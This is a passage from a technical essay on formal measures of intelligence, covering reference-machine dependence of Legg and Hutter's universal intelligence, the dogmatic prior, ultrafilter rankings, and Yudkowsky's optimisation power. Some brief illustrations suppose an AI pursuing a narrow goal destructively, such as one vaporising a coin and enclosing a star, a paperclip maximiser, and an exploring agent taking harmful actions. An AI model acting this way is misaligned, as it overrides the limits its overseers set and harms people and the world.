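*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) showed how far someone could exploit the choice of machine. They could design one that favors any environment, such as chess. On this machine, the one-bit program "1" runs chess. A program that starts with between one and ten 0s and then a 1 never halts. If a program starts with eleven 0s, the machine drops them and runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all the other environments have a combined weight of less than 1/2,000. The machine can still run everything, so it is universal and can be used in the formula. Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter placed near the bottom, would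 score close to 1/2 on this machine, almost the highest score possible.

Hibbard used the same method to build an agent that beats AIXI. A finite table can list what AIXI does after every possible history in its first *n* steps. Given the table, one can define an environment that gives AIXI no reward in those steps and gives some other agent the full reward at each step. If most of the available reward comes in those steps and the machine gives this environment half the weight, the other agent outscores AIXI. This is consistent with AIXI's first place, which is guaranteed only on the machine whose weights AIXI uses.

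A useful measure has to give some environments more weight than others. Equal weights are impossible with infinitely many environments, but Hibbard tried them on a finite set, made up of environments that have a fixed number of internal states and never return to the same one. Every agent then gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. This happens because for each environment that gives a reward of 1 at some point, the set contains another that is identical except that it gives 0 at that point, so agents can't use experience to predict what comes next.

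Hibbard suggested writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with arithmetic, and setting a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum keeps a few very short programs from determining the score. The arithmetic makes it more likely that similar actions have similar results, as they tend to in the physical world. This is a sensible way to design a test, but the test no longer covers every computable environment.

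### How to make AIXI follow any policy

Hibbard's machines change how an examiner scores AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad machine can also ruin AIXI's behaviour. They discount future rewards and scale the total so that every value lies between 0 and 1. Their main construction has four steps:

1. Choose any policy that a computer could carry out, however foolish, such as "do nothing".
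2. Take an ordinary set of weights and combine all the environments into the single mixture that the weights define.
3. Define a new environment that behaves exactly like this mixture as long as the agent keeps to the chosen policy. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there for ever.
4. Give the new environment a weight of 1/2 and the old mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the result is as legitimate as the weights in step 2.

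Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with before observing anything. While AIXI follows the policy, the new environment and the old mixture predict exactly the same observations, so nothing AIXI sees can change the odds between them. With ε at 0.01, the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favor of the new environment, and AIXI remains 99% sure that a single departure from the policy would end all future reward. It therefore expects less than 0.01 from departing, even if the unlikely alternative would give the maximum reward, and it follows the policy as long as the policy's expected reward is above 0.01.

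The punishment need not exist, but AIXI could discover this only by departing from the policy, which it rates as too risky. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and the chosen policy gets every third bit right. AIXI will also get only a third of them right, though it could get about half by tossing a coin. The threat works only if AIXI counts rewards beyond the next one. If it counts only the next reward, it learns to predict the sequence.

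Leike and Hutter also describe a machine on which every policy ties for the highest score if the agent's lifetime is only *m* steps. The machine reads the first *m* bits of each program as a key and uses it to scramble the agent's first *m* actions before the environment receives them. Since all keys are equally likely, every action has the same effects on average.

### Scores from the bottom to the top

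These constructions allow almost any result. Suppose an examiner uses an ordinary machine, and someone builds an AIXI that is dogmatic about a policy that earns close to the least possible reward. This AIXI will score close to the minimum. The examiner can also make an ordinary AIXI score badly by choosing a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, while agents that start with a different action score close to 1.

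Conversely, any computable policy can score close to the maximum. For example, on the machine that is dogmatic about doing nothing, AIXI has the highest score by definition, and it does nothing for a long time. An agent that never does anything behaves the same way until the remaining rewards are too heavily discounted to affect the score much, so it scores almost as high as AIXI.

AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, because when two policies first choose different actions, some computable environment gives full reward forever after one action and none after the other. There is also a theorem that AIXI eventually performs as well as any general agent could, but it does not apply to the set of all computable environments. Leike and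 Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, a considerable concession from Hutter, who invented AIXI and co-wrote the measure.

Mathematicians who work with Kolmogorov complexity usually avoid the problem by proving only results that hold on every universal machine, a practice that *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes and adopts. This approach doesn't work for ranking agents. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, and neither acts at random, then each beats the other in some environment. Hibbard's method can give either of those environments half the total weight, so each agent scores higher than the other on some machine.

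### Looking for the right machine

The machines in these proofs are contrived, so an obvious reply is to exclude them. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change how agents rank, and suggested limiting the number of internal states and symbols it may have. They expected that switching between simple machines would have little effect on highly intelligent agents. They also thought that natural choices of machine would mostly preserve the order of their simple examples, which starts with the random agent at the bottom. Both claims are plausible, but they did not prove either one.

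In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a principled way to choose the machine. He considered how likely one machine is to imitate another, given the length of the translator, and asked whether repeated imitation would settle into a stable distribution over machines. No such distribution exists, so this method cannot show which machines are natural. Averaging over all machines does not help either, because someone still has to decide how much each machine counts. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proved that mixtures of the priors of all universal machines form exactly the same class as the priors of single machines, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing one machine. A predictor in Young's scheme can revise the weights as it reads more data, but the formula for universal intelligence includes no data that could be used to revise them.

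Another proposal is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from some standard machine, which would prevent anyone from giving a complex environment a one-bit program. Leike and Hutter calculated how long the translators for their own machines need to be. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to imitate the standard one. The translator in the other direction needs little more than descriptions of the standard machine, ε and the chosen policy, which can be as simple as "do nothing". The limit on translator length would therefore have to be very strict to exclude the dogmatic machine. Leike and Hutter also point out that someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

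People could instead agree on a machine by convention. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends a "Schelling point", an option that people can settle on because it stands out. It argues that the exact choice matters little if the machine has short interpreters for the languages people want to use. This is a good answer for prediction, the paper's subject. For agents, a convention would ensure that everyone reports the same scores, but it would not show that the highest-scoring agents deserve their rank.

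Genewein and colleagues still describe the universal weights as "not an arbitrary choice", arguing that they follow from first principles in the mathematics of information. Those principles may well justify halving the weight for each additional bit of description length, but they do not determine which machine to use for measuring that length.

### Accepting that the measure is relative

In *Responses to All Criticisms of AIXI*, Cole Wyeth accepts that the weights depend on the choice of machine but denies that this is a defect. A concept can be simple in one language and complicated in another, so the choice of machine builds in some knowledge about the world, and Wyeth sees no reason to expect a perfectly neutral starting point. An agent that believes exploration is likely to be disastrous is right not to explore. If that belief is false, people can correct it by giving the agent a record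 of past interactions instead of waiting for it to experiment.

This would work against the dogmatic prior. A record of one departure from the policy, followed by any reward, would rule out the punishing environment. Four years before Leike and Hutter's theorems, Legg and Veness argued similarly that AIXI should score well on any machine if it may train on samples before the test. But both replies defend AIXI more than they defend the measure, because the formula counts reward from the first step, without training. And if the weights encode knowledge, an agent's score partly reflects how well its assumptions match the examiner's.

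Leike and Hutter attribute AIXI's failures to too little exploration. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores deliberately, and its average performance eventually approaches the best possible on any machine. To do this, it sometimes has to take actions that it predicts will be extremely harmful or dangerous. It may also end up in a trap where no action brings much reward, and it still counts as optimal there because nothing better is available.

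If the choice of machine encodes knowledge, it makes sense to choose that knowledge deliberately. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, since that is where people want agents to be effective. A moderately complex one might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. They chose a very simple machine for their first tests. Each choice is defensible, but the resulting scores measure different things, and an agent that excels at abstract sequences could score lower than one that handles solid objects well.

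### Comparing agents without weights

Samuel Alexander, in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects to the weights regardless of which machine defines them. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine an agent's score almost completely. The exact threshold is not essential, since adding 200 useless bits to every program would put all environments above 100 bits without changing any ranking. On every machine, the weights have a finite total, so a finite number of environments always determines all but a tiny part of the score, as Hibbard had noted.

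Alexander's alternative treats environments as voters. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward there, or for a tie, and a rule turns the votes into a result. It seems reasonable to require that a unanimous preference prevail and that the result between two options depend only on how the voters rank those two. Kenneth Arrow proved that with finitely many voters and at least three options, only a dictatorship satisfies both conditions, meaning that one voter's preference always prevails. In the toy case, the learner wins if the dictator is A or B, and the specialist wins if it is C.

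With infinitely many voters, other rules are possible. Each corresponds to a free ultrafilter, which is in effect a list of winning coalitions. For any set of environments, either that set or its complement is on the list, but not both. A winning coalition still wins if it gains members, and the environments that two winning coalitions share also form a winning coalition. No single environment can win, so no finite group can either. If each environment has one vote, the simple ones that dominate Legg and Hutter's score therefore have no influence on the result.

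Under this method, as with a numerical score, if one agent beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. Alexander also considered teams that act as one member when the first observation is an even number and as the other when it is odd. He proved that replacing both members with more intelligent ones always makes such a team more intelligent, but left open whether the same is true of Legg and Hutter's measure.

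Alexander acknowledges a serious drawback, which is that nobody can use the method to compare two actual agents. The method needs a free ultrafilter, and although these exist, logicians have proved that nobody can write one down. The results also depend on which ultrafilter is used. Alexander regards this as an advantage, since each ultrafilter might represent a different kind of intelligence, but it means that one must still choose an ultrafilter instead of choosing weights.

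### Occam's razor and regret

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, first released in September 2025, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski question the reason for favouring simple environments. They argue that "simplicity" is vague and that they know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Simple and complex things coexist throughout nature, such as elementary particles and galaxies, or cells and mammals. They accept that simplicity can be useful in machine learning, where it helps with computation and with generalising beyond the training data, but that argument does not assume that the truth is simple.

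The complaint about vagueness is only partly fair. Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine, but how to choose the machine remains vague. The other complaint, about Occam's razor, is harder to answer, because the number puzzle that Legg and Hutter offer in support of the razor shows only which answer testers expect.

Dominitz and Manski place the formula within decision theory, the study of how to choose when the true state of the world is unknown. Legg and Hutter use the Bayesian rule, which averages over the possible states using assigned probabilities. Two other well-known rules need no probabilities. *Maximin* picks the option whose worst result is best. *Minimax regret* measures how far each option falls short of the best one in each state, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Decision theory does not rank any of the three as more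 intelligent.

The choice of rule can change the result as much as the choice of machine can. The table shows minimax regret applied to the specialist and the learner, assuming they are the only agents available.

| Environment | Specialist's value | Learner's value | Specialist's regret | Learner's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
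| Largest regret | | | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The specialist scores higher, although the learner scored more than five times as much under the original weights. Under maximin they tie, because each agent's worst result is 0.1.

These rules have problems too. Regret depends on which other agents are in the comparison. A third agent that earned 1.0 in A would raise the specialist's largest regret to 0.9, tying it with the learner. If the comparison covered every computable environment, neither rule would be much use. Some environments never give any reward, so every agent's worst result is 0. For any agent whose first action is not random, there is also an environment that gives no reward after that action and the maximum after any other, so every such agent has a largest regret of 1.

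Minimax regret and maximin therefore need a shorter list of environments, and Dominitz and Manski think a decision maker shows intelligence in drawing up that list. In their view, an intelligent decision maker considers a realistic set of possibilities, without making assumptions that lack good evidence or ignoring credible information. They admit that this moves the vagueness from "intelligence" to "realistic" and "credible". Their field, econometrics, has methods for working out which possibilities remain under given data and assumptions, but researchers still disagree about which assumptions to make.

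## Optimisation power: how improbable a result this good would be

Yudkowsky's measure starts from a result instead of an agent. The score is higher the less likely it was that a result at least as good would have happened anyway. Calculating it requires a preference ordering and a baseline distribution, but no list of environments. Most disputes about the measure concern the baseline.

Yudkowsky introduced the idea in a 2008 essay, *Optimization*, with the example of a Toyota Corolla. The car contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost any other arrangement of them would not be a vehicle. Even among the arrangements that run, most would suit a driver less well. Shuffling the parts of the air conditioner, for instance, would nearly always break it. Some arrangements would be faster or safer than a Corolla, but its designers still had to find one of the tiny fraction that are at least as good.

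### The calculation

Yudkowsky's fuller account, *Measuring Optimization Power*, followed in October 2008. The calculation has three steps:

1. Rank the possible outcomes by the agent's preference ordering.
2. Add up the baseline probabilities of all the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, including that one. If every outcome is equally likely, this is the number of such outcomes divided by the total number.
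3. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of the answer.

In symbols, the optimisation power of an outcome *x* is

OP(*x*) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as *x*),

where P is the baseline distribution. With eight equally likely outcomes, the best has a probability of 1/8 and scores 3 bits. Two outcomes are at least as good as the second best, so it scores −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. The fourth best scores 1 bit and the worst scores 0. A result so good that only one random try in a million would match it scores about 20 bits.

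The ranking has to be consistent. Gene variant A can displace variant B, C can displace A, and B can then displace C. Yudkowsky does not count a process that cycles like this as optimising, because its results have no consistent order.

No score can exceed the improbability of the best outcome. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from coming up heads on its next toss. The AI vaporises the coin, then surrounds a star with machinery to power its search for signs that the coin survived. It scores about 1 bit, because the coin had an even chance of not coming up heads anyway.

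Yudkowsky also relates the score to entropy, the physical measure of disorder. Suppose a switch determines whether the world survives, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it into the right position scores 1 bit. The second law of thermodynamics requires a matching bit of disorder to go somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat, but nobody minds what happens to the photon. Things can therefore get better according to a preference ordering that ignores most physical details, even as total disorder grows, but an agent that cared equally about every photon could not improve anything.

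### Scoring actions and whole systems

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review, extends the measure to actions with uncertain results by taking the expected score. With eight possible outcomes, an action equally likely to lead to the best (3 bits) or the fourth best (1 bit) scores 2 bits, the same as an action certain to lead to the second best.

*Optimisation Measures* (mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) showed that this average is zero only for an action that is certain to bring about the worst outcome. Even doing nothing, which leaves the result to the baseline distribution, therefore has a positive score. With eight equally likely outcomes, doing nothing scores about 1.1 bits on average.

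The average can also give a higher score to an action with a lower expected utility. Suppose there are three equally likely outcomes, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3 and a score of 0.58 bits. Another gives an even chance of the worst or the best, for an expected utility of 2 and a score of 0.79 bits. The gamble scores higher because bits depend on how rare an outcome is, not on how much better it is. The comparison also depends on the baseline. If the worst outcome had a baseline probability of 90% and the others 5% each, the safe action would score 3.3 bits and the gamble 2.2. Several later proposals replace the ranking with utilities to avoid such results.

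An expected score also depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate it. Yudkowsky warns that an observer will underestimate an agent that knows more than they do, because some of its good plans will look bad to the observer. The main sign of this is that the agent keeps doing better than the observer expected.

In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a version for whole AI systems. It compares a system with a "quantilizer", a device that ranks the available actions and picks one at random from the top fraction. Picking from the top tenth is roughly like drawing ten actions from the baseline and taking the best. A system that does as well as a quantilizer picking from the top 1/1,024 has 10 bits of optimisation power. Hubinger likes this version partly because it treats easy and hard goals equally, since some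 actions rank in the top thousandth even when little can be achieved towards a goal.

### Adding bits across tasks

Bits add across independent tasks because probabilities multiply. A top-quarter result on one task (2 bits) and a top-eighth result on another (3 bits) together make a one-in-32 result (5 bits). Claude Shannon required the same property of his measure of information, which was a model for much later work on measuring optimisation.

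The sum is exact only if "at least as good" means at least as good in each task separately. Suppose an agent gets the second-best outcome in each of two tasks with eight possible outcomes. Of the 64 combinations, four are at least as good in both tasks, which gives 4 bits. But suppose the agent cares only about its total points, with outcomes worth from 1 point for the worst to 8 for the best. Its total is 14, which it could also get from the best outcome in one task and the third best in the other. Six combinations now total at least 14, so the score falls to 3.4 bits.

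The difference grows with the number of tasks. If we add up the separate scores of an agent that acts at random in 1,000 such tasks, it gets about 1,090 bits, more than an agent that reliably gets the second-best outcome in 500 tasks. If we instead rank the random agent's total points against those of all possible combinations of outcomes, it would typically score about 1 bit, since roughly half of the combinations would do at least as well. Anyone who adds up bits across tasks should therefore subtract the number expected from chance alone.

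Adding bits across runs also makes a machine seem more powerful the more often it runs. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes a robot that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states. Its total is 3 bits after one solution and 6 after two, although the robot is the same. The commenter suggests calling the total "optimization pressure" and keeping "power" for the expected score on one occasion. Dovetail, a research group that studies optimisation, uses "bits" for the amount of optimisation and "power" for the amount per unit of time, as in physics, but acknowledges that the terminology is not settled.

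Yudkowsky noticed a related ambiguity in Deep Blue. Its programmers did their work once, while the program has to search for good moves in every game. Someone impressed by a hundred wins may therefore credit the programmers with a single achievement, even though the bits of optimisation from each game add up.

### How far a high score is evidence of an optimiser

Yudkowsky calls this a Bayesian view of intelligence. The score measures how surprising a result this good would be if no optimiser were at work, so a high score should be strong evidence of one. The optimiser need not be a mind. Natural selection produced rabbits by keeping useful mutations over billions of years, whereas shaking a box of atoms will not produce one.

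Believing that something is an optimiser also helps with prediction. Someone who plays Deep Blue can be confident that it will win without being able to predict its moves. By contrast, predicting where billiard balls will stop normally requires following every collision.

One commenter objected that Yudkowsky's reading repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. A p-value is a tail probability, the chance of getting the observed result or a more extreme one. Weighing two hypotheses requires the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual result alone under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose any optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimiser, even though the chance of doing at least that well without one is only 1 in 1,024.

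The objection is correct, but part of Yudkowsky's reading still holds, as the case of eight outcomes shows. Without an optimiser, the second-best outcome has a probability of 1/8. If an optimiser would be equally likely to reach either of the top two, the probability is 1/2 and the likelihood ratio is 4, or 2 bits, which equals the optimisation power. If the optimiser would always reach the best outcome, the ratio is 0 and the result rules out such an optimiser. No optimiser that favours better outcomes could make the ratio larger than 4, because the second-best outcome can't be more probable than the best, so its probability is at most 1/2. The same argument works for any number of equally likely outcomes. The score is therefore the most evidence that a result can provide for an optimiser that favours better outcomes, and the actual evidence may be much weaker.

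The score also compares the result with only one account of how it could arise without an optimiser. If heads is the preferred result, thirty heads in a row score 30 bits against a fair coin, but a coin with two heads would produce them without any optimising. *What is optimization power, formally?* argues that the Bayesian reading is just ordinary inference applied to a vague idea, and that nobody could use it to track the pace of AI development. This seems a fair criticism of the evidential reading, though the number itself is precise once someone has fixed the ordering and the baseline.

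### What would have happened otherwise

The simplest baseline counts all possible outcomes equally, but the score then depends on how someone lists them. If the list contains "the laws of physics continue to hold" and 1,023 ways of breaking them, a stone assigned a preference for the first outcome would score 10 bits by lying still. Similarly, an agent that wants to print the smallest possible number scores about 33 bits for printing 0 if the printer can handle ten digits and about 66 if it can handle twenty, although the task is no harder.

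A more sensible baseline is what would probably have happened without the agent. In a discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one critic notes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. Counting all outcomes equally ignores this difference. A baseline that reflects the surroundings might put the chance of ending up with a taco at one in four in Berkeley and one in a million in the desert, so getting one would score 2 bits in Berkeley and 20 in the desert. But the critic asks how anyone could know these probabilities without already knowing how hard the task is, and calls finding the default distribution "the entire problem".

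The baseline must also leave out the agent, which can be difficult when the observer's expectations depend on the agent. Yudkowsky elsewhere imagines a friend driving a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can predict the arrival but not the turns. Suppose the route has ten junctions with three exits each, and only one sequence of turns reaches the airport in time. If the friend turned at random, the chance of success would be 1 in 59,049, so arriving would score nearly 16 bits against that baseline. But if the baseline came from the visitor's own beliefs, and the visitor was 99% sure of arriving, the score would be about 0.01 bits.

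To get 16 bits, the visitor has to ignore the fact that the friend is trying to reach the airport, but still take into account the roads, the car and everything else. To do this, the visitor must already know which part of the world is the agent. So we can use the measure to check whether a suspected optimiser achieves anything unusual, but we cannot use it to distinguish an optimiser from its surroundings.

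A critic in the discussion argued that an observer who knew everything would not find any result surprising, so no system would count as an optimiser. The reply was that the measure depends on how surprising the result would be without the system. Suppose a robot tidies a room that the owner thinks had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it. The robot then scores 11 bits. If the owner becomes more certain that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot, the score rises. Anyone who dislikes reasoning about imaginary worlds can instead prepare the same messy room twice and leave the robot out once.

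This works well for rooms, but estimating a probability of 1 in 2,048 takes thousands of trials without the robot, and a score of 100 bits would require about 10³⁰ trials. It is also unclear what should replace the agent in the baseline. If the baseline contained no animal, an animal that wants to stay alive would score infinitely many bits for surviving, because its survival would have a probability of zero. A baseline in which the animal moves at random avoids this, but it gives the animal credit only for its choice of movements, not for having a body that can move.

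People often use themselves as the baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky suggests that when a person can find a solution without effort, it seems obvious and therefore not improbable, even if a chimpanzee could not find it. He thought this partly explained why many people in 2008 said AI had made no progress. They were counting only what would have taken a human some effort.

However, if two results are judged by the same ordering, no choice of baseline can make the better one score lower, because any outcome at least as good as the better result is also at least as good as the worse one. The measure is more robust in this respect than universal intelligence, where a different reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. The baseline still affects the size of the gap between two scores, how results compare across different goals, and how risky actions rank.

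### Two buttons and ten million bits

The critic who raised the taco example also imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort. But if only one world in a trillion is as good as the best one, and one in four is at least as good as the world with the taco, the first button scores about 40 bits and the second about 2 bits. The critic calls the measure "behaviorist" because it depends only on which world comes about, not on how the agent got there.

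Part of the reply is that these scores come from a poor baseline. Since the buttons are already there, an agent that pressed one at random would get the best world half the time. Pressing the right button then scores 1 bit, and an agent that preferred the taco would also score 1 bit for getting it. The critic anticipates this kind of repair and answers that it makes the score depend entirely on the choice of baseline. Some defenders accept that, but argue that every measure of optimisation assumes something about what would otherwise have happened, whether or not the assumption is stated. Their argument is persuasive, though it also means that two people who agree about what happened can still disagree about the number of bits.

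Yudkowsky treats effort as a separate and more complicated matter. A commenter asked him to compare two tasks in which an agent must output ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same, so only two strings qualify and success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power. In the second, the bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, yet writing the song seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone who tried random strings and learned only whether each one passed. It looks easy because people immediately see a short program that solves it.

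Hubinger prefers a universal prior as the baseline, the kind of distribution that Legg and Hutter use for environments, which gives simple policies more weight than complex ones. Ten million zeros have a very short program, so producing them might score a few dozen bits instead of ten million, while a good song would still score highly. This fits intuition better, but it makes the score depend on the choice of reference machine again. If switching machines changes each program length by at most *c* bits, it changes the probability of a result at least this good by at most a factor of 2^*c*, and so the score by at most *c* bits. A shift of 50 bits hardly matters to a score of a million, but it could outweigh a score of 20.

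### Comparison with universal intelligence

| | Optimisation power | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | An outcome, a preference ordering and a baseline distribution | A policy and a reference machine |
| What it judges | One result, or an action if someone knows the chances | A whole policy |
| Breadth | None required, though bits add across independent tasks | Every computable environment with capped reward, simpler ones counting more |
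| Chance | A lucky result gets full credit unless someone averages | Expected reward, so luck averages out |
| Scale | Only the ranking matters, and scores have no general upper limit | The size of rewards matters, and scores lie between 0 and 1 |

Deep Blue ranks near the bottom for universal intelligence on an ordinary reference machine, but its optimisation power in a game against Kasparov could be very high. If random legal moves would win such a game once in 2¹⁰⁰ tries, a win counts as 100 bits. If the baseline is instead a strong grandmaster who might win one game in four, a win counts as 2 bits. Neither figure measures Deep Blue's ability to do anything besides play chess. Yudkowsky accounted for this by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which adds breadth and efficient use of resources to the raw score.

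The specialist from the earlier tables also overtakes the learner, which led under Legg and Hutter's original weights. Suppose their values in the three environments are results they actually achieved, and the baseline makes each of the results 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 equally likely.

| Environment | Specialist's result | Specialist's bits | Learner's result | Learner's bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
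| A | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.6 | 1.14 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | 1.0 | 3.46 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Total | | 3.7 | | 2.1 |

The specialist wins because a perfect result is much rarer than a fairly good one, and because C now counts as much as A.

The measures differ most clearly when someone succeeds once by luck. Winning a lottery at odds of one in a million scores about 20 bits, as much as an engineer's one-in-a-million design. The act of buying the ticket has an expected score of only 0.00002 bits, but an observer can't calculate that without knowing the odds. Universal intelligence counts expected reward from the start, so the win doesn't change the score. Bad luck can likewise lower the score for a result. In Legg and Hutter's game with the $10 notes, the player who sensibly says "yes" in the thirteenth round dies and scores few bits or none, while the less observant player who survives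 scores more. *Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals* observes that testing across many environments protects agents that use good strategies but happen to fail.

The measures also differ in how they treat the size of a success. Multiplying every reward in an environment by the same positive number leaves optimisation power unchanged, because the ranking stays the same, but it changes how much the environment can add to a universal intelligence score. The drawback of using only the ranking is that bits do not show how much an improvement matters. *How to measure optimisation power* argues that we need not fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one but only slightly better. A reply in the discussion is that the problem may leave little room for improvement. If half of all solutions achieve at least 99% of the possible value, 1 bit is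 enough to reach that level, and another hundred bits can add at most 1%.

Optimisation power has an advantage over Legg and Hutter's formula when an agent wants something other than reward. *Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals* notes that it would be absurd to call a machine that fills the universe with paperclips stupid because it makes few staples. Legg and Hutter's formula comes close to this mistake, since it gives a low score to an agent that ignores the reward signal, however effectively the agent pursues its own aims. Yudkowsky's measure can use the machine's own ordering of outcomes, so a universe full of paperclips scores an enormous number of bits, although it would score almost none if worlds were ranked by their staples.

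## Whether "better" can be made precise

Reaching a goal is different from improving matters, though people tend to confuse these two kinds of success. A climber who wants to stand on a particular summit has a goal with an end point, and on any given day she is either there or not. A runner who wants to get faster has a starting point, her present time, and a standard for comparing times, but no final time at which she would be finished.

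A preference ordering can represent both the climber's aim and the runner's. The climber's ordering has only two levels. If the baseline chance of reaching the summit is one in four, she scores 2 bits of optimisation power for reaching it and nothing for stopping a metre short. The runner's ordering has a level for every possible time, so each improvement raises her score even though there is no best time. A goal like the climber's is therefore the simpler case. The harder question is whether anyone can say exactly what makes one outcome better than another, and by how much.

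### Definitions by improvement

The plainest example in Legg and Hutter's collection is from the AI researcher Roger Schank, who wrote in *Where's the AI?* (Schank, 1991) that "intelligence means getting better over time". He points out that people call a dog dumb when it fails to improve on its mistakes. He meant improvement in the agent, not in the world. A chess program that never changes would fail his definition however well it played, and he accepted that by this standard nobody had yet built any AI.

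Schank did not specify what the agent should get better at, and he thought AI needed substance more than a definition. In practice he asked whether a program's method was likely to "scale up". A colleague at Yale had written a program that recognised the spoken numbers from one to ten by comparing each sound with ten stored patterns. Schank decided it was not AI because the method was unlikely to extend to a whole vocabulary. By 1991 he could imagine a computer that stored every English word, and he admitted that such judgements are guesses about the future.

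In his 1929 lectures *The Function of Reason*, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead made improvement the purpose of reason. He described a threefold urge "to live", "to live well" and "to live better", which reason directs. He argued that survival alone cannot be the standard, since a rock lasts 800 million years and a dog about twelve. He did not claim that his formula was precise, and offered it as a preliminary definition to be "illustrated, distorted, and enlarged" as he went on. He wrote that reason directs the urge towards an end that exists in imagination but not yet in fact, so his account also involves goals. Perhaps people who try to live better usually have to imagine something specific.

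Other definitions in the collection imply a standard without stating it. Anne Anastasi wrote of the abilities required for "survival and advancement within a particular culture", and L. L. Thurstone wrote of acting to the individual's advantage "as a social animal". The AI researcher Hideyuki Nakashima held that the criteria for processing information properly do not exist beforehand, because a system acquires them by processing information. If so, nobody could write down the ordering before the agent starts.

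The psychologist Robert Sternberg has given the fullest reply to the charge of vagueness. *Adaptive Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2021) defines intelligence as what people need to adapt to present problems and anticipate future ones, for the good of themselves, others and later generations. He argues that the rival concept of *g*, the general factor behind scores on intelligence tests, is no clearer, since psychologists have studied it for more than a century and still do not know what it is psychologically. He also argues that his standard is fairly specific, since behaviour that helps humanity flourish meets it and behaviour that wilfully degrades life for present or future generations does not. He answers the objection that people can judge this only in hindsight by saying that experts often predict the harm, but those responsible prefer not to believe them.

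These answers work best in easy cases. Sternberg concedes that many outcomes are mixed, as with cars that carry people quickly but pollute the air, so he scores the quality of a person's thinking instead of its results. That is a sensible way to mark a school exercise, but it doesn't determine whether the world is better with cars than without them.

### What a ranking leaves out

Optimisation power can rank a gamble above a safe action with higher expected utility. This effect is stronger when the best outcome is very rare and only slightly better than the next best.

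| Outcome | Baseline probability | Utility | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Middle | 0.49 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Best | 0.01 | 1.1 | 6.6 bits |

An action certain to produce the middle outcome scores 1 bit and has an expected utility of 1. A 50/50 gamble between the worst and best outcomes scores about 3.3 bits on average but has an expected utility of only 0.55. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.501, so the gamble gains 0.049 over doing nothing, while the safe action gains 0.499, about ten times as much.

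A ranking is enough to settle some choices under risk. One action is better than another, whatever the utilities are, if it has at least as good a chance of reaching each level of the ranking and a better chance of reaching at least one. Neither action passes this test here, because the safe one is more likely to reach at least the middle outcome and the gamble is more likely to reach the best.

### Utilities from choices between gambles

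John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) how to get utilities from preferences. Their theorem concerns an agent that compares gambles as well as certain outcomes, and it requires the agent's preferences to meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
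- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: an agent that prefers A to B keeps that preference when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option.

An agent that meets all four behaves as if it had a utility function and always chose the gamble with the highest expected utility.

The continuity condition gives a way to find the numbers. The worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and the best gets 1. The utility of any other outcome is the chance of the best, with the worst otherwise, that would be exactly as good as getting that outcome for certain. Ann, who needs $2 for the bus, would be indifferent between a certain $1 and a 10% chance of $2, so her utility for $1 is 0.1. Ben, who mainly wants a $1 coffee, would need a 90% chance, so his is 0.9.

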